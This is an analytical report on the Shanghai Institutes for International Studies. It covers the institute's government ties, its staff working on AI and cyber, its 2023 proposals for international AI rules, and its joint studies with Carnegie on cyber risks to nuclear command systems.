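# The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies on AI and global governance

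## What SIIS is and how it is tied to government

The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS, 上海国际问题研究院) is a foreign-policy think tank in Shanghai. It was founded in 1960, and its first president, Jin Zhonghua, was a serving vice mayor of the city. According to the *Introduction* on its website, SIIS was one of the earliest government-affiliated think tanks in China to specialise in international studies. It routinely describes itself as "dedicated to informing government decision-making", a phrase that also appears in *Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS)*, a profile on the website of the German energy think tank Agora Energiewende.

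Most of that work concerns conventional diplomacy, such as relations among the major powers, regional politics, the United Nations and Taiwan. SIIS took up AI late, largely through cybersecurity. In 2017 it began a joint project on cyber attacks and nuclear weapons with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. In October 2023 it released a report on international rules for AI, written with authors from Peking University. Its staff also discuss AI and cybersecurity with Western scholars and former officials. Most public information about these activities comes from SIIS and its partners, so it helps to know first who funds and directs SIIS.

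### Money, control and structure

In *上海市2026年市级部门预算* (2026), its budget as a department of the Shanghai city government, SIIS classes itself as a fully state-funded public institution that advises the central government and the Shanghai municipal government. It planned for an income of 64.46 million yuan in 2026, about 9 million US dollars. Public funds supply 56.07 million yuan of that, or 87 per cent, and SIIS expects to earn most of the rest from its own professional activities. It planned to spend 37.66 million yuan on staff.

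The Shanghai government funds SIIS but shares control of it with Beijing. Xin (2019), in *Chinese Foreign Policy Think Tanks’ Policy Influence*, described this arrangement as "dual leadership", a common feature of Chinese institutions below the central level. The city appropriates the money each year, decides appointments and occasionally gives instructions on particular research projects. The Foreign Ministry issues most of the guidance on what SIIS studies. SIIS calls itself a "foreign ministry-accredited" advisory institution, which fits that account. Its closest counterpart in the capital, the China Institute of International Studies (CIIS), belongs to the Foreign Ministry outright.

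As of January 2026, SIIS had ten internal departments. Six are research institutes, covering international strategy and security, global governance, the world economy, foreign policy, public policy and innovation, and Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao. The other four are administrative, including the office of the Communist Party group, which also serves as the personnel department. The number of research centres is unclear. SIIS's undated introduction counts eight centres for area studies, while its *Centers* page, also undated, has eleven entries, including one for the study of Shanghai.

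Chen Dongxiao was president of SIIS as of 19 October 2026, according to the institute's *Visits*. Chen studies the United Nations, Chinese foreign policy and China–US relations. *CHEN Dongxiao* (2025), a biography from Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies, describes Chen as a "senior policy adviser to the government" who has led research projects for the Foreign Ministry, the Finance Ministry and the Taiwan Affairs Office. An earlier president, Yang Jiemian, chairs SIIS's academic advisory council. Yang ran SIIS from 2007 to 2013 and by 2019 sat on the Foreign Ministry's policy advisory group, according to China-US Focus' *Jiemian YANG* (2019). When the British ambassador visited in July 2026, Yang discussed global AI governance with the delegation, SIIS (2026) reported.

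### The people who work on AI and cyber

None of the six institutes focuses mainly on AI. A cyberspace centre and the Institute for Public Policy and Innovation Studies do most of the AI work, and they share some staff.

The centre is the Research Center for Global Cyberspace Governance. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021), the joint study from the Carnegie project, says SIIS co-founded it in December 2018 with the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), Fudan, Nanjing and Xiamen universities, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and others. The Chinese team consulted two professors from the PLA university for that study, so the military connection was not just nominal. In its introduction, SIIS instead names the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body that oversees internet policy, as its partner in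 what is evidently the same centre. In English, SIIS now mostly calls it the Center for International Cyberspace Governance.

Claims about the centre's standing have also become more modest. The profile printed with the 2021 study says the centre serves "the highest levels of Chinese policymaking" on cyberspace and foreign relations. SIIS's current web page for the centre, *Center for International Cyberspace Governance*, says the centre offers "intellectual support" to the cyberspace administration and to Chinese digital companies expanding abroad. The page now lists AI security and governance as one of the centre's three subjects and names a single expert.

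For years the leading figure was Lu Chuanying, who led the Chinese side of much of the cyber work. Lu has a first degree in computer science and a doctorate in international politics. An old staff page, SIIS's *Lu Chuanying*, lists Lu as secretary-general of the cyberspace centre and deputy director of the public policy institute, with research projects sponsored by the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the state internet regulator. By March 2026 Lu had moved. CGAIG's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026), an account of a meeting at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, lists Lu as associate dean of the School of Political Science and International Relations at Tongji University, also in Shanghai. Lu may still have a role at SIIS. An undated profile, CISS, Tsinghua University's *LU Chuanying*, lists Lu as both a Tongji professor and deputy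 director of a "Center for International Governance of Cyberspace", which could be another translation of the SIIS centre's name. But the profile also includes Lu's old SIIS titles, so it is weak evidence of a current role.

Feng Shuai now holds Lu's former title of secretary-general, though neither biography gives the date of the handover. SIIS's *Feng Shuai* also lists Feng as deputy director of the Institute for International Strategic and Security Studies, with interests in AI, international relations theory, Russia and Eurasia. Feng has since spoken on AI under the SIIS name, warning in a talk at the 2026 Shanghai Forum that large language models had already entered military command systems (Feng, 2026, *Global AI Governance Is Being Disrupted by Rapid Technological Iteration*). It is less clear who took over Lu's other job at the public policy institute.

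Two researchers at that institute appear at events on technology. Wang Tianchan, an assistant professor, took part in the March 2026 workshop at Fudan, where Chinese scholars met researchers from the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organises international discussions of AI risk. Zhou Yiqi, a senior fellow, spoke on innovation and China–US relations at an October 2025 roundtable described in SIIS's *“Shanghai Nanjing Plus” 2025* (2025). Zhou's commentary in China-US Focus' *Zhou Yiqi* is about the Middle East. SIIS's *Institutes* lists the institute's official remit as cities, global public policy, comparative politics and the management of public affairs, and does not mention AI. So this is a small group with other duties, and several of its members came to AI from regional or security studies. Its output could change considerably if one person left.

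### Official and unofficial talks

Much of SIIS's work on AI consists of meetings with foreigners. Diplomats classify such meetings by who attends. Track 1 dialogue is between governments. *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), from CISS, Tsinghua University, is about one example, the China–US dialogue on AI that the two countries' leaders had agreed to resume by May 2026. In Track 1.5 dialogue, serving officials take part in a private capacity alongside non-officials. Track II dialogue is unofficial discussion between scholars, former officials and other experts from different countries, and nothing they agree on binds a government.

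An SIIS researcher at a Track II meeting is unofficial in the sense that they hold no government office and cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf, but the city of Shanghai pays their salary. Many Chinese participants are in a similar position. Fan Yang, a Xiamen University lawyer on the Chinese team for the Carnegie study, advises both the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration on international negotiations and also joins Track 1.5 and Track II talks, according to *Dr Fan Yang*, a profile from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. A Western participant who wants a message to reach Beijing might see these ties as an advantage, but they also make it hard to tell a private opinion from a prepared one. Xin notes that some large state-funded forums serve partly to publicise official policy, and that SIIS and CIIS may use them to send messages "in line with official instructions".

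### How its work can reach officials

SIIS reaches officials most directly through written reports. In its 2026 budget, it lists internal reports, along with articles and books, among what its researchers are to write, and it wants advisory reports that officials can act on. Outsiders do not normally see these reports. Ministries also commission research, as Chen's and Lu's biographies show, and may consult individual scholars before a negotiation, as they do with Fan.

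SIIS is also tied to government through its people. Xin reports that staff can spend a year or two in posts at the city's foreign-affairs bodies and then return. Yang Jiemian is the younger brother of Yang Jiechi, who at the time of Xin's study ran the office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the Party's top foreign-policy body. Xin thought this link "surely" helped SIIS keep an elevated position, but a link to one official at that time is weak evidence of SIIS's access in 2026.

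Officials and researchers meet at forums, and Xin argues that a minister who hears a good idea there may adopt it. Xin concedes that senior figures sometimes leave right after their keynote speeches, and they may not read the record afterwards.

SIIS also explains China to foreigners. The budget sets aside 3.13 million yuan for academic exchange in 2026, including 1.2 million for conferences and 550,000 for receiving foreign guests. The stated aims include improving the international image of China and Shanghai through "academic diplomacy" (学术外交) and strengthening China's voice in international debate. The programme has five research priorities, including diplomatic theory, global governance and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and trade links abroad, but AI is not a separate priority.

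### How much influence it has

In its introduction, SIIS describes itself as "informing and shaping China's foreign policy", and Chen told American visitors in October 2025 that it was both a "think tank" and a "do tank". But some of the specific work it cites is fairly ordinary. In its annual report for 2014, SIIS took credit for policy recommendations on the first World Cities Day, which Shanghai hosted, and for studies of the city's public diplomacy.

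Scholars outside SIIS are more cautious and disagree with each other. Xin's literature review includes a 2002 article by Bonnie Glaser and P. C. Saunders whose title contains "Increasing Influence" and a 2012 chapter by Quansheng Zhao whose title contains "Limited Impact". Xin's own study examines SIIS most closely. It is independent of SIIS but not of the Chinese state, since Xin works at Shanghai International Studies University and city and national authorities funded the research.

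For the study, Xin counted the meetings that SIIS and CIIS held on the Belt and Road from the third quarter of 2014 to the third quarter of 2017, and recorded who gave keynote speeches. Xin judged that the data would not allow a direct measure of influence.

| Meetings with a keynote speaker from | SIIS (144 meetings) | CIIS (86 meetings) |
|---|---|---|
| The Foreign Ministry system | 18 (12.5%) | 39 (45.3%) |
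| Central economic ministries and agencies | 11 (7.6%) | 10 (11.6%) |
| Provincial-level government (for SIIS, Shanghai) | 20 (13.9%) | 6 (7.0%) |
| Foreign policymaking bodies visiting China | 25 (17.4%) | 30 (34.9%) |

The gap in access to the Foreign Ministry is large, as one would expect from the two institutes' affiliations. Xin also concludes that SIIS is closer to central policymakers than to the Shanghai government that funds it, but this conclusion is less secure. Shanghai officials spoke at about as many SIIS meetings as Foreign Ministry officials did. Xin's case depends on the more exclusive formats (workshops, regular dialogues and lectures), where central officials appeared and Shanghai officials almost never did, and SIIS held only 19 of those in three years. Still, several SIIS researchers took a similar view in interviews, objecting to the label "provincial-level" and claiming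 "very direct channels" to the leadership in Beijing before accepting that their money came from Shanghai.

Xin also compared the timing of the meetings with that of central policy documents on the Belt and Road. The numbers of meetings and documents rose and fell roughly together. In 2015 the documents peaked in the second quarter and the meetings in the third, while in 2016 and 2017 the peaks coincided. If think-tank discussion had been driving policy, the meetings would probably have peaked first at least some of the time. Xin argues that the institutes needed time to do research after hearing from the leadership, and that everyone followed the top leaders' ideas. On that reading, SIIS mostly helps to work out policies whose direction others have chosen, which is a narrower form of influence than "shaping" foreign policy.

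None of this evidence concerns AI. The Belt and Road was Xi Jinping's signature project, and several ministries were already working on it. AI governance is newer and more technical, so a few specialists might have more room to supply ideas that officials lack. But they might have less room because the leadership takes a close interest in AI.

### Whose views its authors express

SIIS is a government-affiliated institute. The state provides most of its money, decides appointments and guides its research, and a Party office handles personnel. SIIS authors are therefore unlikely to publicly oppose a settled policy of the Chinese government, and their agreement with such a policy does not count as an independent endorsement.

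A signed article by an SIIS researcher is not a government statement, despite the institute's affiliation. SIIS's researchers cannot commit the Foreign Ministry to anything, and they write on many questions where Beijing has no detailed position. When one of them proposes something that is not in official documents, the idea might be the researcher's own, a ministry might have commissioned it, or officials might want to see how foreigners react before they adopt it. Readers can rarely tell which from the text alone. If the same idea later appears in a government document, there is a stronger case that the researcher influenced policy. But the researcher and the official may both have been following the same speech, as the timing of the Belt and Road meetings suggests can happen.

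## SIIS's own proposals for international AI rules

SIIS's fullest set of proposals on AI is its October 2023 report, *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which describes who was writing rules for AI, what the rules covered and how China could shape them. Six of the seven authors worked at SIIS, two of them as interns. The seventh, Tian Li, directed an internet research institution at Peking University. SIIS released the report jointly with that institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), according to CISS's *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* (2023). The report carries the usual notice that the views are the authors' own, but SIIS's president, Chen Dongxiao, was its editor-in-chief. The Chinese version, *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* (鲁, 田 and colleagues, 2023), differs from the English in a few places that affect the argument.

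### Who was making the rules

Lu and colleagues looked most favourably on the United Nations. In June 2023 its secretary-general, António Guterres, backed the idea of an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. They saw this as a sign that the UN wanted to move from agreeing principles to enforcing them, and thought such a body could become the basic structure for future rules. Before that, 193 states had adopted eleven ethical principles drawn up by UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in 2021, and nearly 100 countries had joined informal talks on lethal autonomous weapons since 2014.

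The paper accuses the United States, Britain and the Netherlands of trying to "monopolize dominance" over the rules. It says Washington works through "small circles" of partners. For defence, Washington has NATO's AI strategy, an AI partnership among allied militaries, and AUKUS, its pact with Australia and Britain. For technical standards, it has the Quad (with Japan, India and Australia), a trade and technology council with the European Union, and an AI initiative with India. For values, it has the Summit for Democracy and a task force on AI and human rights. The paper argues that Washington uses these groups to turn its domestic rules into shared ones, which it then presents as international.

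These groups all existed, but listing them does not show that they were meant to shut others out. China works through groups too, and the report describes its efforts in the G20, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation approvingly. The report is also inconsistent about a February 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague. It first presents the summit as an example of Western agenda-setting, because the Dutch hosts did not invite Russia, and later as an example of the cooperation that major powers need, because more than 60 countries, including China and the United States, signed its joint statement.

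The authors place developing countries last. In their account, these countries had little say, partly because their AI industries were behind and partly because they lacked the "motivation and awareness" to take part. The authors say developing countries "should quickly awaken". They describe China as the representative of this group and as one of the few non-Western countries already speaking up.

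### What the rules cover

The paper divides the rules into five domains. Ethics has long been a key area, and UNESCO, the US Defense Department and the Chinese government have all issued principles that call for fairness, transparency and accountability. International security covers autonomous weapons and the effects of AI on nuclear safety. Technical safety covers the reliability of the technology itself. Innovation covers research funding, talent and infrastructure, and social development covers matters such as jobs and education, where existing arrangements could be improved, according to the paper.

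SIIS proposes three technical safety principles for developing AI. They are hard to recognise in English because the translator rendered established research terms word for word.

| English report | Chinese version | Usual English term | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "scalable supervision" | 可扩展监督 | scalable oversight | Methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too extensive for them to check unaided |
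| "mechanism interpretability" | 机制可解释性 | mechanistic interpretability | Working out how a model produces its answers by studying the computations inside it |
| "hazard capability test" | 危险能力测试 | dangerous capability testing | Testing whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone build a weapon or break into a network |

The paper's definitions are looser than this. It describes scalable oversight as effective supervision while people develop, use and update AI, so that nobody uses it to endanger human safety. That could be any regulator's job, whereas researchers mean the harder problem of checking a system that may outperform its supervisors. The paper also says the world had done "considerable work" on all three principles, but most of its examples concern something else, such as standard terminology, legal liability or a China Telecom framework for running telecoms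 networks. None is a test for dangerous capabilities. So in 2023 the paper used some of the vocabulary of AI safety research without working out how to turn it into international rules.

They also discuss value alignment, the problem of keeping AI consistent with human goals, ethics and values. They call it one of the major challenges in AI safety and want "full-chain" governance of it, from design to use. As evidence of concern, they cite the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They do not dispute the statement or assess the risk themselves. None of their recommendations to China mentions extinction or loss of control over AI.

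### Safety and development

The authors say China gives development and safety equal weight, but their reasoning favours development. They say all other values rest on the principle that "development is the top priority", a slogan from China's reform era, and they describe innovation as the "goal and destination" of international rule-making. In their view, safety matters because without it "the achievements of development will be lost", and governance exists to make development go better. They also argue that domestic rules should not sacrifice technological or industrial progress.

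The authors also write, under the heading of "responsible artificial intelligence", an official Chinese phrase, that all work from basic research to application must stay safe and controllable. They do not say who would decide that a system had failed this test, or whether its developer would then have to stop. Their main example of balance is China's 2023 rules on generative AI services, which support the industry while setting ethical requirements for what the services produce.

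This ranking is not unique to China. The British white paper that the authors discuss was called *A Pro-innovation Approach to AI Regulation*. But because of the ranking, readers should not take the passage on extinction risk as support for slowing AI down.

### What the authors want China to do

The paper's advice is based on four principles, which have English labels even in the Chinese version. "AI Governance by UN" makes the UN the main forum. "AI for Development" makes economic and social progress the main goal. "AI for Stability" calls for stable arrangements between major powers. The last label, "AI Implication by Private Sector", is garbled, but the Chinese text clearly calls for AI applications built on companies' knowledge, experience and resources.

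They then recommend five steps:

1. China should work through the UN. It should help to negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, and a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026.
2. It should coordinate the positions of developing countries, combine them with its own and argue for them in negotiations.
3. It should give priority to AI development in the Global South, sharing its experience of uses such as smart healthcare and agriculture.
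4. It should set up talks on AI safety and stability with the United States, Britain and other technology powers.
5. It should encourage Chinese AI companies to become the "main force" in international rule-making.

The weapons ban is the most specific of these proposals. In Chinese, Lu and colleagues offer it as an example of what China should do, but the English version wrongly says that China "will jointly formulate" such an agreement. Someone who reads only the English could mistake a think tank's advice for a government commitment.

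The second and third steps raise a conflict of interest that the report does not discuss. China would speak for developing countries while its companies sold to them, and the report describes Southeast Asia and the Middle East as "potential markets". Countries that buy Chinese AI may want rules on data, prices or liability that Chinese suppliers would resist. The argument for the arrangement is that many of these countries have few AI specialists to send to negotiations, so having a large partner speak for them may be better than having no representation.

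The advice on companies has a similar problem. The paper argues that large technology companies know the risks best and are keen on rules. It also calls these companies the main beneficiaries of the AI industry, but does not consider that they might use their place in the talks to weaken the rules. Western governments face the same difficulty because they rely on their own companies for this expertise.

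### Rivalry with the United States

Lu and colleagues see the rivalry between major powers as mainly about who writes the rules, and they want those powers to hold talks "to seek consensus and prevent miscalculations" even while they compete. They give no agenda for the talks and no example of what the two sides might agree on. They also do not mention chips or export controls, although the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China a year earlier.

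In a 2021 commentary for the website China-US Focus, SIIS's Lu argued that the release of Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive detained in Canada, was a chance to restore trust in science and technology, and that a new crackdown on China would be badly timed. In another commentary that year, Lu argued that China and the United States could not cooperate without trust because almost all technology eventually touches on cybersecurity.

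By 2026 SIIS's Feng Shuai, who also co-wrote the 2023 report, was describing a more complete separation. In a talk at the Shanghai Forum, Feng said the United States was using export controls and entity lists, which restrict sales to named foreign organisations, to impose "blockades". Feng said China was responding by developing its own chips and adapting its models to them, and that the two countries were forming "parallel technology ecosystems". Feng added that Chinese, American and European systems of governance were developing without really converging. If Feng is right, common technical standards will be harder to agree on than they seemed in 2023. Talks to prevent accidents or misunderstandings about intentions would still be possible, since they do not require shared technology.

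SIIS's journal, *国际展望*, has published more detailed work on this rivalry, though much of it is by scholars outside SIIS. 张 and 唐 (2023), in *拜登政府的芯片产业政策*, argue that President Biden's chip policy combined subsidies at home, cooperation with allies and decoupling from China, and that export controls forced other countries to choose sides. They expected tighter controls and closer scrutiny of investment in China. 秦 and 江 (2023), in *拜登政府对华技术地缘政治竞争*, describe a strategy of blocking China's access to high-end technology while moving lower-end production to its neighbours. They thought this strategy would face limits, partly because those neighbours could not absorb enough industry.

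*美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (丁 and 江, 2025), an article on military AI, blames the United States for raising the risk of nuclear escalation and an arms race. It recommends that China build up its own AI-enabled forces while seeking common rules and cooperation with Washington. These recommendations could conflict, because American planners may see a Chinese build-up as a reason for their own. Jiang Tianjiao (江) of Fudan University, who co-wrote this article and the one on Biden's strategy, also worked on a 2026 report with SIIS. SIIS chose to publish these articles, but they may not reflect its own researchers' views.

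Lu's recent work no longer counts as SIIS's either. By October 2025 Lu was publishing from Tongji University, where 鲁 and 才 (2025), in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, saw room for China and the United States to cooperate on AI safety, international standards and the spread of AI weapons. In *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition*, Lu (2026) contrasts an American focus on building better models with a Chinese one on applying them and suggests, more hopefully than Feng, that the two paths may converge.

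### Who should lead

The 2023 report faults Western governments for seeking control of the rules, then urges China to seek something similar. The English translation makes this aim sound milder, saying that China should strive "to gain the initiative". In the Chinese original, 鲁 and colleagues wrote 主导权, meaning leading or dominant power, which is also their word for what the West is trying to monopolise. They use the Chinese word for initiative, 主动权, elsewhere, for what the United States and Europe hope to keep.

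In the paper's defence, it objects to monopoly. Seeking to lead within the UN, where every state has a seat, is different from writing rules among allies and then exporting them. Most large states want to lead, and it is not odd for a Chinese institute to advise China to do so. But the argument depends on China accepting UN rules that it dislikes, and the paper never considers a case in which the UN or developing countries want something that China does not.

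They were also suspicious of the AI safety summit that Britain was planning for late 2023. Lu and colleagues thought Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had "inadvertently revealed" that its real purpose was to secure joint British and American leadership in future technology. They added that Britain wanted an international AI regulator in London so that it could control the debate. China still attended the summit, which closed on 2 November, the day CISS announced the report.

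Li Yan, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing, later cited China's attendance at the summit as a sign of the country's openness. Li's essay appears in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* (2024), a collection of Chinese writing on AI governance. China's attendance makes it hard to describe the summit as another small circle, but it does not prove the SIIS report wrong about British motives. A government can distrust a host and still want to take part, and the report itself recommends talks with Britain.

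### The proposals since 2023

On 18 October 2023 Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles on how countries should develop and govern AI. Its text, reprinted in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案*, overlaps with the SIIS report from the same month. Both call for a stronger voice for developing countries and oppose exclusive groups, and the initiative supports discussing an international AI governance institution under the UN. The two also differ. The initiative asks AI suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty, encourages open-source AI and opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that cut off supply chains, a point the report leaves out. Unlike the report, it does not propose stability talks between major powers.

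The overlap is weak evidence that SIIS influenced the initiative. Both texts call for AI that is auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy, in that order, but the SIIS report uses the phrase when discussing an earlier set of official Chinese principles. China had also presented five principles on AI to the UN Security Council in July 2023. SIIS and the government probably drew on the same material. In January 2024 Lu, then still at SIIS, published an essay explaining the initiative, which was already government policy. Lu praised the initiative as a correction to the small circles and listed many of the same Western partnerships as the report.

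The UN has since created new AI bodies, but not the regulator the SIIS authors wanted. In 2025 the General Assembly resolved to create an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as Li Yan recounts in CGAIG's *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026), the first issue of a journal from a Fudan University centre. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. The two bodies are for scientific assessment and discussion, not for inspecting AI developers as the atomic agency inspects nuclear sites. The SIIS authors had also set 2026 as the year for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In May of that year, Feng called UN progress slow and reported that armies had tested drone swarms and robotic dogs in combat.

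Feng also co-wrote an article in the journal with Zhang Tianyu, a master's student at SIIS. They examine three kinds of organisation: the UN system, groups of states such as the G7 and G20, and technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. They argue that these organisations set rules, host talks, pool resources and supervise AI, and that this work proceeds from building consensus to writing rules to carrying them out.

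The tone differs from that of 2023. Feng and Zhang credit the G7, a group of mostly Western powers, with the first self-regulation framework for developers of advanced AI models, and note that its members coordinate efficiently. They also concede that international organisations have little power to enforce their rules, that member states' interests diverge and that governance resources are concentrated in developed countries. These limits also apply to the 2023 proposal to put the UN at the centre. Much of the article's evidence for what the organisations achieve comes from their own documents, so it is more useful for learning what each organisation does than for judging whether that work is effective.

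SIIS's most recent joint work on the subject is *The Global South in the Global Governance Initiative*, a report released with two Fudan bodies and the University of International Relations on 25 April 2026. Zhao Long of SIIS led the research team, but the two named contributors to the AI section, Yao Xu and Jiang Tianjiao, are from Fudan (CGAIG, 2026). In 2023 the SIIS authors had described developing countries as lacking motivation, but Yao and Jiang describe these countries' demands as "highly clear" and credit them with practical models of their own in fields such as farming, healthcare and multilingual AI. Yao and Jiang blame the remaining obstacles on Western technology blockades, imported Western rules, and shortages of computing power, skilled people and regulatory capacity.

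They recommend that developing countries build risk rules suited to their own development, create shared resources for governing AI and coordinate their positions. This gives these countries a more active role than the 2023 report did, which focused on China gathering and presenting their views.

In July 2026, days after the Geneva dialogue, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a new intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai. *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (富, 2026), an article for the state news site China Economic Net, reports that China also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years and cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union. The training and the centres resemble what SIIS recommended for the Global South. But these are pledges, and 富 notes that practical problems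 remain, such as whether foreign regulators will trust Chinese test reports.

WAICO is harder to reconcile with the 2023 report, which proposed no new organisation and called for the UN to play the central role. The report also objected to Britain's hopes of hosting an international AI regulator in London, on the grounds that Britain would use it to control the debate. A similar objection could be made to WAICO, which is based in Shanghai and was promoted by China. A defender could answer that an organisation for cooperation and training has less power over its members than a regulator, and can work alongside the UN. The strength of that answer will depend on whether WAICO starts to write rules, and on how much say members other than China have over them.

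## The joint studies with Carnegie on cyber conflict

SIIS began working with the Carnegie Endowment well before it wrote about AI rules, and AI is only a small part of their joint studies. The first, published in April 2021, is about cyber intrusions into the networks that serve nuclear forces. The second, published in March 2022, is about governments publicly accusing each other of hacking.

### How the teams wrote the 2021 study

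The working group first met in Washington in March 2017. It met three more times in Beijing, the last in November 2019. The teams also held seminars in Shanghai in 2018 and Beijing in 2019, and more than ten online. At first the participants doubted that people outside government could discuss such a secret subject. Perkovich and colleagues report that they went ahead once they knew both governments would welcome the research, though neither had promised to endorse the results.

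Four of the seven authors formed the Chinese team: Lu Chuanying and Xu Manshu from SIIS's cyberspace centre, Li Bin of Tsinghua University, who had been a senior fellow at Carnegie, and the lawyer Fan Yang. Both teams consulted people with technical or military experience. The Americans consulted included a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command, and the Chinese included SIIS's Feng Shuai and two researchers from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons.

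The China-United States Exchange Foundation, based in Hong Kong, funded SIIS's part. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, funded the American part.

The teams finished the draft in English, then translated and revised it together, word by word, for publication in both languages. On several points they agreed only on how to describe their disagreement. The text still carries some weight, because scholars on the Chinese state payroll signed a document that sets out American doubts about China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and about whether China's leaders control their own cyber operators. Both teams were evidently able to publish this wording, and Beijing presumably did not object strongly enough to stop it. But publication does not mean that either government adopted the study. Carnegie issued it as a working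 paper and takes no institutional position on policy, and the teams left any action to the two governments.

### How an intrusion could lead to nuclear war

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces. Perkovich and colleagues also count supporting equipment, such as power supplies. States have good reasons to spy on a rival's NC3: they might get early warning of an attack, or reassurance that none is coming. The danger begins when the rival notices:

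1. Technicians find something wrong in a network that serves nuclear forces. It could be a fault, a human error or an intruder.
2. If it is an intruder, they cannot tell what the intruder wants. Spying on a system and preparing to disable it require much the same access.
3. They may not know who is responsible. A third country or a terrorist group could pose as China or the United States, and either of those could pose as someone else.
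4. Leaders must consider that the intruder might cut them off from their own weapons. If they wait, they may lose the ability to retaliate, so they come under pressure to act first.

A government can act first without firing, by raising the alert level, letting local commanders launch if communications fail, or planning to launch as soon as sensors report incoming missiles. Each of these steps makes it harder for an enemy to disarm the country, but also makes an accident more likely and can look like preparation for a strike.

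Perkovich and colleagues think China and the United States are badly placed to manage this. Washington bases its policy towards Russia on the idea that each can destroy the other, but it has not accepted the same principle with China. China has far fewer nuclear weapons and worries that the United States could destroy most of them in a first strike. The Chinese participants also assumed that Washington knew China could not do the same to the United States. Perkovich and colleagues suggest that China may therefore underestimate how much its spying would alarm American officials. This is one of the study's more useful points, because such a mistake requires no hostile intent.

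The study describes a plausible route to war but gives little basis for judging how worried to be. It relies on public information and hypothetical scenarios, and it does not estimate how likely any of this is. It also acknowledges that cyber operations can be less provocative than other kinds of attack, because the damage is often temporary and leaders face less pressure to retaliate if the public never hears of it.

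### A scenario with a shared system

The study describes four types of scenario. Two involve spying, one inside the core of NC3 and the other in systems connected to it. In the third, a state with no nuclear aim attacks a system that conventional and nuclear forces share. In the fourth, mutual suspicion turns a malfunction or false alarm into a crisis.

The attack on a shared system is described only in outline, so the details here are illustrative. Suppose China and the United States are fighting a conventional war over disputed territory. American commanders want to stop China's conventional missiles, so they disrupt the network that controls them. Perkovich and colleagues think China may use a single command system for its conventional and nuclear missiles. The Americans may not know which nuclear units depend on the network, since China keeps such details secret.

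In this scenario, Chinese leaders lose contact with some of their nuclear forces. They already suspect that the United States wants to be able to disarm them, and they cannot rule out that the attempt has begun. They disperse their missiles and loosen the controls on launching them. American satellites detect the movement, and Washington has to decide whether China is protecting its nuclear weapons or getting ready to use them. Neither side wants a nuclear crisis, and each reacts fairly sensibly given the information it has.

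It could happen in the other direction too. Both countries rely on satellites that serve conventional and nuclear forces alike, and US defence officials have said that a planned command network for all the armed services will be "intertwined" with NC3.

The authors discuss AI briefly and warn that adding it to warning and command systems could make those systems harder for their operators to understand and false alarms more likely.

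### What the study recommends

Each country could take some steps alone and in secret. It could put every cyber operation through political, technical, operational, intelligence and legal review to consider what would happen if the other side discovered the operation or the code spread. It could make its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) harder to disrupt by isolating nuclear networks and adding backup power and communications. The authors also advise against loosening restraints on nuclear use. They think the most feasible start is for each government to run internal reviews and exercises, then brief its top leaders.

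Other steps need an agreement, or at least matching promises. The two groups of experts often differed over these.

| Proposal | Chinese participants | US participants |
|---|---|---|
| No cyber intrusion into the core of the other side's NC3 | Generally in favour | Mostly against |
| Control over third parties, such as hackers working from a country's territory | Doubtful that it was feasible in the political climate | In favour |
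| Official talks on cyber risks to NC3 | Largely in favour, but worried that the stronger side would gain more | In favour |

Perkovich and colleagues also suggest that only leaders who can authorise nuclear use should be able to authorise an attack on NC3, and that the two countries explore a promise not to target the satellites NC3 depends on.

The ban on intrusions into core NC3 is the most ambitious idea. The two governments could agree on a general list of protected systems, or each could name some of its own. If neither wanted to reveal that much, a country that found an intruder in a core system could tell the other side, which would then be expected to withdraw. The US experts thought such a promise would weaken deterrence, because they assumed China would start any war and they wanted to keep the option of disrupting its missiles. They also doubted that China would keep its word,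 and neither side could easily check whether the other was complying. The Chinese participants doubted that China could mount an equally effective attack on American NC3, so by their own account China would have given up less under the ban than the United States.

### Trust first or steps first

A more general disagreement recurs throughout the study. Chinese officials believe the two countries must build trust before they can settle specific disputes, while American officials believe countries build trust through specific actions, often acts of self-restraint.

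The United States wants China to acknowledge that it has offensive cyber forces and to discuss how it would use them. China wants the United States to acknowledge that American cyber forces are superior and could threaten China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The Chinese side sees requests for information about capabilities as another form of spying when there is no trust between the two sides. Chinese experts also complain that the United States asks for dialogue while taking hostile action. They point to a cyber working group set up in 2013, which collapsed after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers.

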